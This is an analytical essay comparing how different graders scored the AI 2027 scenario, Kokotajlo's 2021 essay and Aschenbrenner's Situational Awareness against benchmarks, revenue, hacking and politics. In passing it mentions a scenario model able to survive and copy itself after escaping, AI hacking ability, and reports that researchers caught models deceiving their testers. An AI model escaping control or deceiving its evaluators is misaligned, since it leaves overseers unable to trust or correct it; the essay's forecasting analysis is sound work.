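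A comparison with a survey also depends on when each forecast was made. AI 2027 beat the survey on OSWorld, but most of its advantage came from being published later, when a higher score was already known. The best score was 24.5% when people answered the survey and 38% when AI 2027 came out. From those starting points, the survey expected a rise of 35.5 points over the year, and AI 2027 implied a rise of 34.5 points over nine months.

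Forecasts for FrontierMath changed a lot after a single model release. The median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, and about 10% too high afterwards. AI 2027 was written with months of news that the survey's respondents didn't have, and a fair comparison of the two would allow for that.

The best baseline would be other forecasters' answers to the same questions on the same day. In the Metaculus Cup, top human forecasters and AI systems compete on about 50 questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in one recent tournament humans took the first two places and an AI came third. AI 2027 has not been tested in such a contest, and the survey is the closest substitute.

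The comparison also depends on who was surveyed. Epoch AI considers the respondents more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, so a baseline from the general public would probably make AI 2027 look better on revenue. The survey also makes some of the scenario's errors look less unusual. The AI 2027 team calls public salience its biggest prediction error, but the respondents, who hold similar views, overestimated it too. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier.

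In contrast, Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* graded public forecasts about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results. The survey avoided that bias in the choice of claims by asking everyone the same questions, but it still attracted people interested in AI.

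One entry in Taylor's list refers to "the AI 2027 Marcus-Brundage tasks", which could be confused with the AI 2027 scenario. The tasks come from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, and the result of that bet will not grade the scenario.

### What the timeline groups had in common

The survey can also show whether people who expect powerful AI soon predict the next year more accurately. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. On the AI research benchmarks, those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, with an average score of +0.059 against −0.014 for the earlier group. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

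A year of benchmark results gave almost no reason to trust one group over the other. This is partly because people can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmark scores are poor evidence of the ability to do useful work. Epoch's analysis identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

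Matthew Barnett made the same point about AI 2027 itself, in a prediction that Taylor collected. He doesn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, or the share of Americans in the labour force to halve by then. But he expects the scenario to look "~correct based on vibes until around 2029".

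## Comparing the grades given to the same claims

The table below gives each grader's verdict on nine claims from AI 2027. "Late" means behind the scenario's date, "missed" means the grader considered the claim wrong, and a dash means the grader's write-up gives no verdict. The forum columns are *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (July) and *Checking in on AI-2027* (October), and the tracker column is based on the tracker author's forum posts. Second Thoughts has no column because its review took its figures from the authors' February grading.

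| Claim | Forum, July 2025 | Forum, October 2025 | Authors, February 2026 | FutureSearch, April 2026 | Tracker, 2026 | Authors, later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 85% by mid-2025 | Late | Late by weeks | Late | – | Late (April) | Dropped (August) |
| OSWorld, 65% by mid-2025 | Late | Late by weeks | – | – | Late (mid-2026) | Dropped (August) |
| Revenue | – | – | Slightly early | – | On pace or early (mid-2026) | Early (May) |
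| Valuation | – | – | Late | – | – | On pace (May) |
| Uplift | – | – | Late | – | Late, no public proof (mid-2026) | Late (August), early (November) |
| Hacking ability | – | – | On pace when helping people, unclear alone | Came true, timing not graded | Early (April) | – |
| Government involvement | – | – | – | Early | Early (April) | – |
| China | – | – | – | Absent so far | – | Missed on nationalisation, on pace on the model gap (August) |
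| Lead over US rivals, 3–9 months | – | – | Missed | – | – | – |

Only 23 of the 54 cells contain a verdict, and no claim has one from every grader. Scorecards with similar totals usually cover different parts of the scenario.

### Agreement and disagreement

The graders agree most clearly on SWE-bench Verified. All four who graded it put it behind schedule, but they disagree about how far. The October post measured the delay in weeks, while the tracker's author later put it at 10 to 12 months.

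The difference comes from how long the last three percentage points would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 82%, and the October post treated that as close to the 85% target. Aaron Staley replied that the best score with several attempts had risen by only 1.8 points in four months, so at that rate reaching 85% would take almost seven more months, until spring 2026. His projection was much closer to the tracker's later estimate.

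The graders also used different scores. Lifland and Kokotajlo give 74.5% as the best score of mid-2025, from Claude Opus 4.1. The October post gives the same model 80%, probably because it counted several attempts at each problem. A commenter on the July review cited 74.9% for GPT-5, slightly above Lifland and Kokotajlo's best score. Epoch AI puts the best score at the end of December at 80.9%, below the 82% that the October post reported for September. None of these figures reaches 85%, so the verdict "late" holds for all of them, but how late depends on which figure the grader used.

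The prediction was close to the trend at the time. In the comments on the July review, Staley listed the single-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. They rose by about 3.5 points a month, a rate that would have given about 83% by the end of August. AI 2027 missed mainly because scores levelled off that summer.

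Another commenter suspected in 2025 that models had seen some of the benchmark's answers in training. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, OpenAI has since reported such contamination, along with flawed tests. These problems don't clearly support either side, because leaked answers raise scores and tests that reject correct code lower them.

The graders agree that the 65% target on OSWorld was met late and disagree only about which version of the test counts. The table still lists AI 2027's next target, 80% by early 2026, as open. The same blog comment gives GPT-5.4's score on the newer version as 75.0% by mid-March 2026. A straight line between AI 2027's two predictions gives about 77% for that date, so the model was roughly a month behind the forecast.

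Some grades appear to disagree only because they were given on different dates. In February the authors graded valuation as late, but in May they graded it as on pace because the price had risen. In August they graded uplift as late, but in November they graded it as early because METR had published its assessment of Anthropic in between.

FutureSearch and the tracker both graded government involvement as "early", while *AI 2027 vs. Reality* put the political response more than a year behind the scenario. These grades can all be right, because FutureSearch and the tracker looked at the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic, and *AI 2027 vs. Reality* looked at how the public and politicians had reacted to AI in general.

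Only one grader has checked the claim about the lead over US rivals, although much of the plot depends on it. A second grade for that claim would be more useful than a fifth for SWE-bench Verified.

### Why the headlines can't be averaged

The authors' 65% and 75% are speeds, while the tracker's 51% is a share of claims, so the average of the three, 64%, is meaningless. "Weeks, not months" is a delay, and "postponed" describes a change in the authors' beliefs.

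The share of claims that came true on time can't be converted into an average pace. Suppose a scenario makes ten claims, each due after ten months. If all ten come true one month late, the average pace is 0.91x, and none came true on time. If nine come true on time and the tenth takes 100 months, the average pace is also 0.91x, but 90% came true on time.

A delay can be turned into a speed if the grader knows when the clock started. The October post's delay of about one month on a five-month prediction is a pace of 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83x. The July review's doubling of the timeline is 0.5x. On this scale, the October post was the most favourable of the four:

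| Grader | Date | Pace | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| July forum review | July 2025 | 0.5x | Two benchmarks |
| October forum check | October 2025 | 0.83x | Mainly two benchmarks |
| Authors | February 2026 | 0.65x | 15 predictions |
| Authors | August 2026 | 0.75x | A revised list of predictions |

Even these shouldn't be averaged. All four periods start in April 2025, so the average would count the first months four times and the most recent ones once.

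This scale does not measure changes in belief. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, but the AI Futures Project was still using 65% as its pace.

### Hacking: Agent-1 or Agent-2?

FutureSearch and the tracker's author both counted Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability in AI 2027's favour. But FutureSearch matched it with AI 2027's description of Agent-1, while the tracker's author matched it with Agent-2. By the second match, the ability arrived about a year earlier than AI 2027 forecast.

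The tracker's author also cited FutureSearch as having made a similar comparison between Mythos and Agent-2. FutureSearch did compare Mythos with the Agent-2 passage, but on the ability to survive and copy itself after an escape, not on hacking, and judged that Mythos didn't have that ability. Its review therefore doesn't support the claim that hacking came a year early.

Neither grader used the scenario's most exact figures, which are in one of its supporting forecasts. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expected OpenBrain's best internal model to score 80% on the hacking test Cybench in December 2025 and 100% a year later. With those figures included, the scenario offers at least four yardsticks:

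| What AI 2027 describes | Date in the scenario | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 is "a good hacker" | Late 2025 | Mythos, April 2026 | On pace, or up to about four months late |
| 80% on Cybench | December 2025 | 82% at the end of 2025 | On pace |
| Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once | February 2027 | Mythos, April 2026 | About ten months early |
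| Agent-2 could survive and copy itself if it escaped | January 2027 | FutureSearch's judgement that Mythos couldn't yet | Not due in April 2026 |

The first verdict is a range because Mythos shows that AI was a good hacker by April 2026, but earlier models may have met such a loose description. Lifland and Kokotajlo, whose evidence stopped at the end of 2025, already thought AIs were very strong at hacking when assisting people.

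The Cybench comparison deserves the most weight because Dean fixed the test, the score and the month in advance. It is still inexact, since he allowed the AI ten attempts at each problem, with feedback on whether each answer was right, and required it to cost no more than a human. He also expected internal models to be ahead of public ones, while the 82% is a published score. But the test has only 40 problems, so the two-point difference is less than one problem.

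The argument for "early" rests on what Mythos found. According to FutureSearch, the flaws included a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Dean's other measure depends on how long a skilled team would have needed to find them if it had looked, and the flaws' ages show only how long people had overlooked them.

He calls it the hacking horizon. An AI has a horizon of five hours if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five people five hours. He forecasts a horizon of 50 minutes for December 2025, five hours for December 2026 and 24 hours for April 2027. Measuring Mythos on this scale would largely settle the matter. A result near an hour would mean that AI hacking ability was slightly behind the forecast, and a result near 24 hours would support the tracker's verdict.

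Until then, "on pace" is the better grade for hacking skill, and "early" is defensible only for the scale at which Mythos could search.

### China: grading an absence

FutureSearch in April 2026 and the authors in August both graded China partly on what they hadn't heard.

Not hearing about an event is evidence only if people would have heard about it by then. Suppose a grader gives a 30% chance that China has begun to merge its AI projects, and an 80% chance that outsiders would know if it had. If no news arrives, the probability of a merger falls to about 8%. But in April the merger wasn't yet due, so a lack of news shouldn't have changed the grader's estimate of whether the scenario was right.

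Dean's forecast supports the authors' assumption that news of a merger would have got out. He expected China to do little to keep its algorithms secret until it stole an American model in early 2027. In his forecast, DeepCent's protection of those secrets is still at level 1 of 5 in December 2026, enough to stop only amateurs. With secrecy that weak, China would find it hard to hide a merger of its leading AI companies, although a government can guard a political decision more closely than its companies guard their code.

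Other parts of the China story aren't due yet. In Dean's account, China moves its researchers to an isolated site by early 2027, so a grader who finds no such move in 2026 has learned little.

In March 2026, Manifold traders gave nationalisation a 9% chance. That agrees with the authors' later verdict, but it is a forecast and not a second grade.

The scenario also makes a claim about China that can be checked without political news. Dean gives DeepCent's best model 50% on Cybench in December 2025 and 90% in December 2026. If OpenBrain's scores rise in a straight line between the dates he gives, it passes 50% in March 2025 and 90% in June 2026, so DeepCent is nine months behind at 50% and six months behind at 90%. Graders could compare those gaps with the scores of real Chinese models. The authors instead used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers more skills but wasn't part of the original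 prediction.

### Which scorecards borrow from others

Ten of the table's 23 verdicts come from the authors. Six come from the tracker, which uses the authors' grades as one of its reference points, and three come from FutureSearch, which co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast. Only the remaining four, from the two forum posts, come from graders with no such connection, and all four are about SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld.

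| Assessment | What it borrows |
|---|---|
| Second Thoughts, spring 2026 | The authors' 65% overall, 17% for uplift and 80% for revenue and valuation |
| Tracker, April 2026 | The authors' grades as a check on its labels |
| FutureSearch, April 2026 | The authors' revised medians and their new estimate of how fast time horizons double |
| Authors, February 2026 | The AI Digest survey, as a second example of forecasters overestimating SWE-bench Verified |

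Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the survey in the last entry together with the AI Futures Project. But the respondents made their own forecasts, so the survey is still useful evidence of what other people expected.

Graders do little harm by borrowing a measurement, such as a revenue figure, provided it is correct. But a grader who borrows a judgement repeats the first grader's choices about baselines, dates and weights. When Second Thoughts reported that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, it added no new information about the pace, only the reviewer's view that the authors had averaged the wrong things together.

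Two graders can also depend on the same evidence without borrowing from each other. FutureSearch and the tracker both relied on Anthropic's report about its own model, Mythos. If that report exaggerated what Mythos could do, both verdicts on hacking would be too favourable.

Some estimates are anchored more directly to the authors' figure of 65%. A reader who had written about AI 2027 the previous November commented on the authors' February post that, if pressed, he would have put the forecast's accuracy at 75–80%. He gave that estimate only after seeing theirs.

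### Placing a new scorecard

A reader who meets a new verdict on AI 2027 can place it with six questions:

1. What is the object? It may be the scenario's text, the authors' medians or a later model of theirs.
2. Which claims are on the list, and did the grader choose them before looking at the results?
3. On what date did the evidence stop?
4. What is the unit: a speed, a share of claims, a delay or a change of belief?
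5. How much weight does each claim get, and does one event count several times?
6. Which sources are new, and which are other people's grades?

A reader of the AI Futures Project blog posted a grade produced by ChatGPT, which estimated on 15 March 2026 that progress was running at 70% of the pace in AI 2027, with a range of 60–80%. The authors' own February grade of 65% also measured pace against the scenario. ChatGPT started from that figure and raised it slightly for recent news, so its grade is an adjustment to theirs. It gave no weights, and its evidence included results on SWE-Bench Pro and BrowseComp, for which AI 2027 made no predictions. The grade is therefore at most weak evidence that progress had quickened since February.

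The procedure also works for scorecards of other forecasts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* answers the sixth question openly. It draws on public reporting and two earlier evaluations, and the grader discloses that Claude helped substantially with the research and drafting. If its grades match those of the two evaluations, a reader shouldn't treat the three sets of grades as independent.

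## How two earlier forecasts were graded: What 2026 Looks Like and Situational Awareness

The summary of AI 2027 that Manuel reposted lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario. The best known of these is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, has no such link to AI 2027, but it also predicts that AI will do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Several people have graded each of these two earlier forecasts, and more of their predictions have come due than AI 2027's.

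### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* with much the same method as AI 2027, covering 2022 to 2026 one year at a time. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged anyone who held that against him to show an equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user graded the claims for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The user listed everything that could reasonably count as a prediction, including "The hype is building", and scored each claim for correctness and difficulty. Correctness ran from 0 (clearly wrong) to 2 (clearly right). Difficulty ran from 1 to 5, with 1 for something people generally knew already, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculation in line with a trend, and 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. The work took about an hour, under two minutes per claim, and the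 user mostly went by intuition.

| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Sum of the rows | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |
| Totals as published | 35 | 19 | 8 | 6 | |

The published totals of 19, 8 and 6 are wrong, since they add up to 33 and the rows add up to 35. A commenter noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that there must be 37 claims. The user found 33 predictions by hand, and an AI model then found two more, both about 2022. The user may have added these two to the 2022 row but not to the totals. That would explain the gap, since the row has exactly one ambiguous claim and one wrong one.

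The published average for correctness, 1.43, doesn't match the table either, because 19 right and 9 partly right claims give 1.34. The user changed several scores after showing a draft to Lifland, so the numbers may come from different versions. These errors are too small to change the main result that a little over half the claims were fully right.

The essay's claims were less accurate for later years. One of its nine claims about 2022 was wrong, compared with five of 16 about 2024. These numbers are small, and if the claims were equally accurate for every year, at least five of the seven errors would still fall in 2024 about 14% of the time. But the share of fully right claims also fell every year, and the user expected a decline.

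The claims that most impressed the user were these:

- AI companies' revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so.
- Nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024.
- The largest training run would use about 5×10²⁵ FLOP.

For the last claim, the user first cited a model trained with 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, 14 times less than predicted, then switched to Grok-2, at about 3×10²⁵, after a commenter suggested it. The switch made the grade more accurate, but the claim was about the largest run of the year, so a grader should identify that run before comparing it with the prediction.

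The user thought the worst claims were that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 and that new chip factories would ease the chip shortage. Seven factories had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. A commenter disagreed about the hype prediction, calling it "completely on the money".

Kokotajlo earned most of his credit from fairly safe claims and made his errors on bolder ones. The user multiplied each claim's correctness by its difficulty and got an average of 3.37. Dividing that by the average correctness gives an average difficulty, weighted by correctness, of about 2.4. This is between expert consensus and speculation on trend. Every claim that the user marked clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. The same weighted average is 3.0 for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whom an earlier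 study graded on the same scale, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

### Testing o3-mini as a grader

The user also tested OpenAI's model o3-mini on both parts of the grading, finding the predictions in the text and deciding whether they had come true.

o3-mini did fairly well at finding predictions. It listed 29, and the user accepted 23, including two the user had missed, so the model found about 21 of the user's 33. It sometimes merged several predictions into one, and it skipped whole passages, including the claim that AIs wouldn't attempt clever deceptions. It also invented dates. Kokotajlo had written that in 2024 China's leaders would privately expect to annex Taiwan sooner, and o3-mini turned this into a prediction about 2030.

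o3-mini was much worse at grading. Its knowledge ended in October 2023 and it had no web search, so the user compared grades only for 2022 and 2023. On the 0–2 scale for correctness, its scores differed from the user's by 0.75 on average. The table above lists 12 right claims, five ambiguous and two wrong for those years. Marking all 19 "right" without reading them would give an average difference of only 0.47, and marking them all "ambiguous" would give 0.74. If the comparison covered roughly those claims, o3-mini did no better than a grader who ignored the evidence.

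The user still found most of the model's explanations compelling, and blamed the disagreements on facts the model could have looked up. Anyone who judged the model by how reasonable its explanations sounded would therefore have trusted its grades too much. The user hoped that a version with web search could cut the average difference to about 0.2.

### "He got it all right"

Less than six weeks after the LessWrong evaluation, Alexander used the essay to introduce AI 2027 to readers of Astral Codex Ten. "He got it all right," he wrote of Kokotajlo, then added "Okay, not literally all" and listed three exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that an AI would beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

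Alexander lists three exceptions, while the evaluation found seven wrong claims and nine doubtful ones. His list leaves out the chip factories and the fading hype. Two of his exceptions were events that came early. The export controls took 14 months instead of 35, a pace of about 2.5x on the scale used for AI 2027. A tally could count that prediction as right because the controls happened, or as wrong because they came more than a year and a half early.

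He also wrote, more mildly, that someone who didn't know the publication date could take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". This description holds up better, since over half of the essay's claims were right. He told readers that the team did not expect to be as lucky again.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in early 2026, in an interview with Collier for the magazine Asterisk (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). Collier told him that his predictions had been "frighteningly accurate". The two also went through the predictions for 2025 and 2026, which the LessWrong evaluation hadn't covered.

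The best prediction for 2025 was that companies would lose interest in making models bigger and instead make them "run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs" before answering. Kokotajlo used "bureaucracies" to mean systems in which several AIs call on one another and check one another's work, now called agent frameworks. He also described models writing "notes-to-self", now known as chain of thought, but expected this to work badly in 2024. For 2026 he predicted that useful AI assistants would finally arrive, which Collier called "very spot-on".

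Kokotajlo was right that agents would come but wrong about how companies would train them. He expected language models to be trained on games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough, but companies used maths, coding and web research instead. He thought he should have checked the business case, since processing video is expensive and playing games with users would bring in little extra revenue. A grader who marks only the outcome would count this as a hit, but the mistaken mechanism matters if readers want to rely on the forecaster's understanding.

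Collier also treated the claim about bigger models as a partial miss, because companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and Kokotajlo agreed. This claim was one of the three that the LessWrong user admired most.

On propaganda, Kokotajlo first said that he had "basically missed this". What 2026 Looks Like describes AI-driven persuasion splitting the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, including one run by conservative Christians with its own email and payment systems. The closest real event was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. Later in the interview Kokotajlo became less sure, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so the effect could be negligible or exactly as large as he had predicted. He ended by agreeing that he was probably wrong.

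That verdict is right. The prediction is wrong even if many bots go undetected, because anyone who uses the internet would notice if it were divided. A commenter under the interview argued that Kokotajlo had got propaganda right, citing flattering chatbots, automatic content removal and recommendation systems. Those exist, but the essay made a much more specific claim.

Collier thought Kokotajlo had underestimated how long things take in the physical world, citing the chip factories. Kokotajlo agreed about the factories but disputed that he made this mistake generally. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and he now put the number in the billions. He had also predicted no visible effect on economic growth. The LessWrong user likewise thought Kokotajlo had been too cautious about capabilities.

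### Delisle's audit of the straight lines

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, and Fortune (2025) reports that he then turned his essay, *Situational Awareness*, into the investment thesis for a hedge fund. The essay measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He expects training compute to grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year and better algorithms to add another half, so that "effective compute" grows tenfold a year. He expects a third gain from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent that uses tools.

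In a June 2025 one-year retrospective on *Situational Awareness*, Nathan Delisle of the University of Chicago checked these rates against public data. He found that they "mostly check out" but warned that the work was "inherently noisy".

For raw compute, he started from GPT-4, which used about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP and came out in March 2023:

expected compute = 2.1×10²⁵ × 10^(0.5 × years since March 2023)

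Claude Opus 4 came out 26 months (2.2 years) after GPT-4, so the formula gives about 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP. Delisle estimated 1.5×10²⁶, a figure he called speculative. That is under 60% of the expected amount, but the formula gives that level for about 20 months after GPT-4, so the model was only about six months behind. On the scale used for AI 2027, the pace is 0.78x. xAI's Grok 3 was well above the amount the formula gives.

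Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training at the time, was the furthest below expectations, with 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fifth of the expected compute. Delisle suggested that counting overheads, such as the calculations that update the model, could multiply Behemoth's figure by two to six and close most of the gap. This would narrow the gap only if GPT-4's figure already includes the same overheads, since otherwise both figures would rise together and Behemoth would be just as far below.

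His check on algorithms has a bigger problem, because it spreads the gains over too short a period. He multiplied the gains from better optimisers, sparse models (which use only part of the network for each word) and better data. His cautious estimates of 1.5, 2 and 1.2 multiply to 3.6, and his optimistic estimates of 2, 3 and 1.8 multiply to almost 11. He divided these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4" and got 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, centred near Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But June 2025 was 27 months after GPT-4, and some of his evidence dates from late 2024 and 2025. Over 27 months, the same gains come to 0.25 to 0.46 a year, so even the optimistic estimate is slightly below Aschenbrenner's.

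One reader also doubted the gain from optimisers, because many new ones are said to bring large savings but few companies adopt them. Without that gain, the cautious estimate drops to 0.17 a year. The public evidence Delisle collected therefore doesn't confirm the rate Aschenbrenner predicted. Algorithms may still have improved that fast, since companies keep their best methods secret.

The starting date also makes the forecast look better because 15 of the 27 months that Delisle graded had already passed when Aschenbrenner published it.

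Delisle found spending and chip production roughly on schedule. The four largest cloud and internet companies planned to invest about $320 billion in 2025, though not all of that was for AI, against an expected $300 billion for AI worldwide. But the largest single training clusters had only 100,000 to 150,000 top-end chips, against an expected 300,000. He put AI's share of US electricity at 2.3–2.9%, close to the expected 3%, but he included power that companies had contracted for as late as 2027, which raised the figure for 2025.

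### Two scorecards made with AI

In March 2026, Harris had Anthropic's model Claude check the main claims of *Situational Awareness* against evidence from the web, then had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. Harris wrote the prompts and framing for the resulting piece, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris 2026), and made clear that the analysis was Claude's.

Claude found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecast, benchmark scores were about as expected, and revenue and the government's response were behind it. It thought Aschenbrenner's most consequential error was expecting that open-source models would fade and that secret American algorithms would give the US a lasting lead.

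This setup avoids o3-mini's main handicap, because Claude could look things up. But Harris didn't compare Claude's grades with those of a person working separately, so it's unclear whether they are closer to a careful human's than o3-mini's were. A second AI can catch errors of reasoning, but it is less likely to notice that an important claim is missing from the list, as happened here. A reader named huw objected that the evaluation had underemphasised the essay's central question, whether the US and China would enter an arms race. Harris agreed and added a section on it. He also posted Claude's reply to huw, explaining that he didn't have a developed view of his own. When another reader pointed him to Delisle's audit, Harris thought it looked more careful and thorough.

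In June 2026 a forum user called Edison published the two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*. Edison, who also used Claude, estimated that more than 30% of the text was AI-generated. Edison graded three claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge, and promised to state in advance what would change each grade. The post gives such conditions for only four of the eight:

| Claim | Grade | What would change it |
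|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025/26 | On track | Wrong if, by the end of 2026, AI can't do most entry-level tasks without human cleanup |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track | Wrong if the next generation is more than ten times below the trend, or a major company abandons scaling |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track | – |
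| Open-source models fade | Wrong | Open if they fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations, or if they mostly copy leading models and companies find a way to stop that |
| AGI by 2027 | Open | Wrong if no system has automated a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028 |
| The US government launches an AGI project by 2027/28 | Open | – |
| Intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early | – |
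| Superintelligence and decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early | – |

Conditions of this kind improve on most scorecards of AI 2027 because they stop a grader from changing the standard after seeing the result. Some of these are too loose, though. Llama 4 Behemoth, the worst case in Delisle's audit, was less than a factor of ten below the trend for raw compute, so a generation of models like it would leave the scaling grade unchanged. Edison admitted that "meaningful" in the AGI condition is still undefined and asked readers to help define it before the deadline. METR's November assessment of Anthropic has made a definition more urgent.

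The scaling grade also rests on Delisle's audit, which was already a year old, so it inherits his calculation for algorithms.

A reader disputed the one "wrong" grade, arguing that open models were still far behind the best ones and that investors clearly believed secrecy protected the leading companies. Edison put the gap at three to six months and still held that this was the opposite of fading, but conceded that "fade" and "no lasting advantage" are different claims and that the margin for calling it a clear miss wasn't huge. Edison had chosen the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice, such as treating AI models as state secrets, depends on it. That choice is defensible, but a grader who tests only whether the best models stayed proprietary would mark the claim right.

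*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) covers more of the politics, using evidence up to May 2026. The reviewer found that most forecasts about technology and energy had come true or were on track. For example, Aschenbrenner predicted that models would improve by thinking longer before they answer, a few months before OpenAI released o1, its first model of that kind. Most of the political forecasts had so far failed, and in some cases the opposite had happened. The leading AI companies hadn't merged, and the US had loosened its export controls, which Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten. The reviewer thought his optimism about making AI safe had held up worst, because researchers had since caught models deceiving their testers.

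### One claim: $100 billion of AI revenue

The grade for the revenue claim can depend heavily on which companies the grader counts. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner asks when "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" will reach a $100 billion "revenue run rate from AI (products and API)", meaning annualised revenue. The claim therefore covers one established company and only its AI revenue.

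He arrived at mid-2026 by "very naively" assuming that revenue would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and double every six months. But growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so revenue would get there in autumn 2026. If the doubling starts from the $2 billion OpenAI reportedly had in February 2024, revenue reaches $100 billion in December 2026. The table shows how far several figures were from each version of the forecast.

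| Revenue counted | Date | Run rate | If $100 billion is due on 1 July 2026 | If revenue doubles from $2 billion in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI business | January 2025 | $13 billion | Under 1 month late | 5 months early |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | $10 billion | 7 months late | 2 months late |
| Highest figure in Harris's evaluation | March 2026 | $60 billion | 1–2 months late | 4 months early |
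| Anthropic | End of March 2026 | Over $27 billion | Up to 8 months late | Up to 3 months late |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Up to 10 months late | Up to 4 months late |

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the August figure for OpenAI. The Anthropic figure follows from the same source, which reports that the company's revenue reached $9 billion in 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

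Only Microsoft clearly fits Aschenbrenner's wording. Its AI revenue was almost exactly on schedule in January 2025, but it was growing by 175% a year (2.75-fold), and the forecast needed fourfold growth. At that rate, it would have reached about $55 billion by mid-2026 and $100 billion in early 2027. These figures are extrapolations, so a proper grade needs a 2026 figure from Microsoft or Google.

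Edison did not grade revenue in the scorecard but judged it behind "on any of these accountings". Edison cited revenue of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic, but neither is the kind of established tech giant Aschenbrenner meant. The Anthropic figure was also out of date by June. A company that triples its revenue in a quarter grows by 44% a month, so a revenue figure can be badly wrong within weeks.

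The companies' combined revenue would reach $100 billion sooner. OpenAI was above $40 billion in late August, so Anthropic needed no more than $60 billion, a little over double its March level, for the two to pass $100 billion. But the claim was about one company, and adding Microsoft as well would count some revenue twice, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

Harris's evaluation first called revenue the "clearest miss", at $60 billion against a predicted $100 billion. A reader, Linch, replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially since April hadn't begun, and Harris softened the wording. Linch was right, because revenue that doubles every six months and reaches $100 billion on 1 July would be only about $71 billion at the end of March.

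The same revenue figure can be far behind a forecast in dollars but only slightly behind in time, so two reports of it can seem to disagree. Counting from February 2024, OpenAI's $40 billion was about 63% of the level that a six-month doubling gives for late August 2026. But OpenAI reached $40 billion only about four months late over those 30 months, a pace of 0.86x.

The grade "behind" also understates how bold the forecast was. Aschenbrenner allowed about a year and a half for revenue to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* reports that the fastest US companies took seven years. Even in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive was hinting at $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). The fairest grade is that Aschenbrenner missed the date but was close on the growth rate.

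### What a good record is worth

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his success with the 2021 essay should raise her confidence in AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. He thought AI 2027 was easier because it looked less far ahead, but harder because it covers more technological change. The 2021 essay runs from models that predict text to chatbots and then agents. AI 2027 adds large groups of agents working together, AIs that keep learning while in use, new designs and an intelligence explosion.

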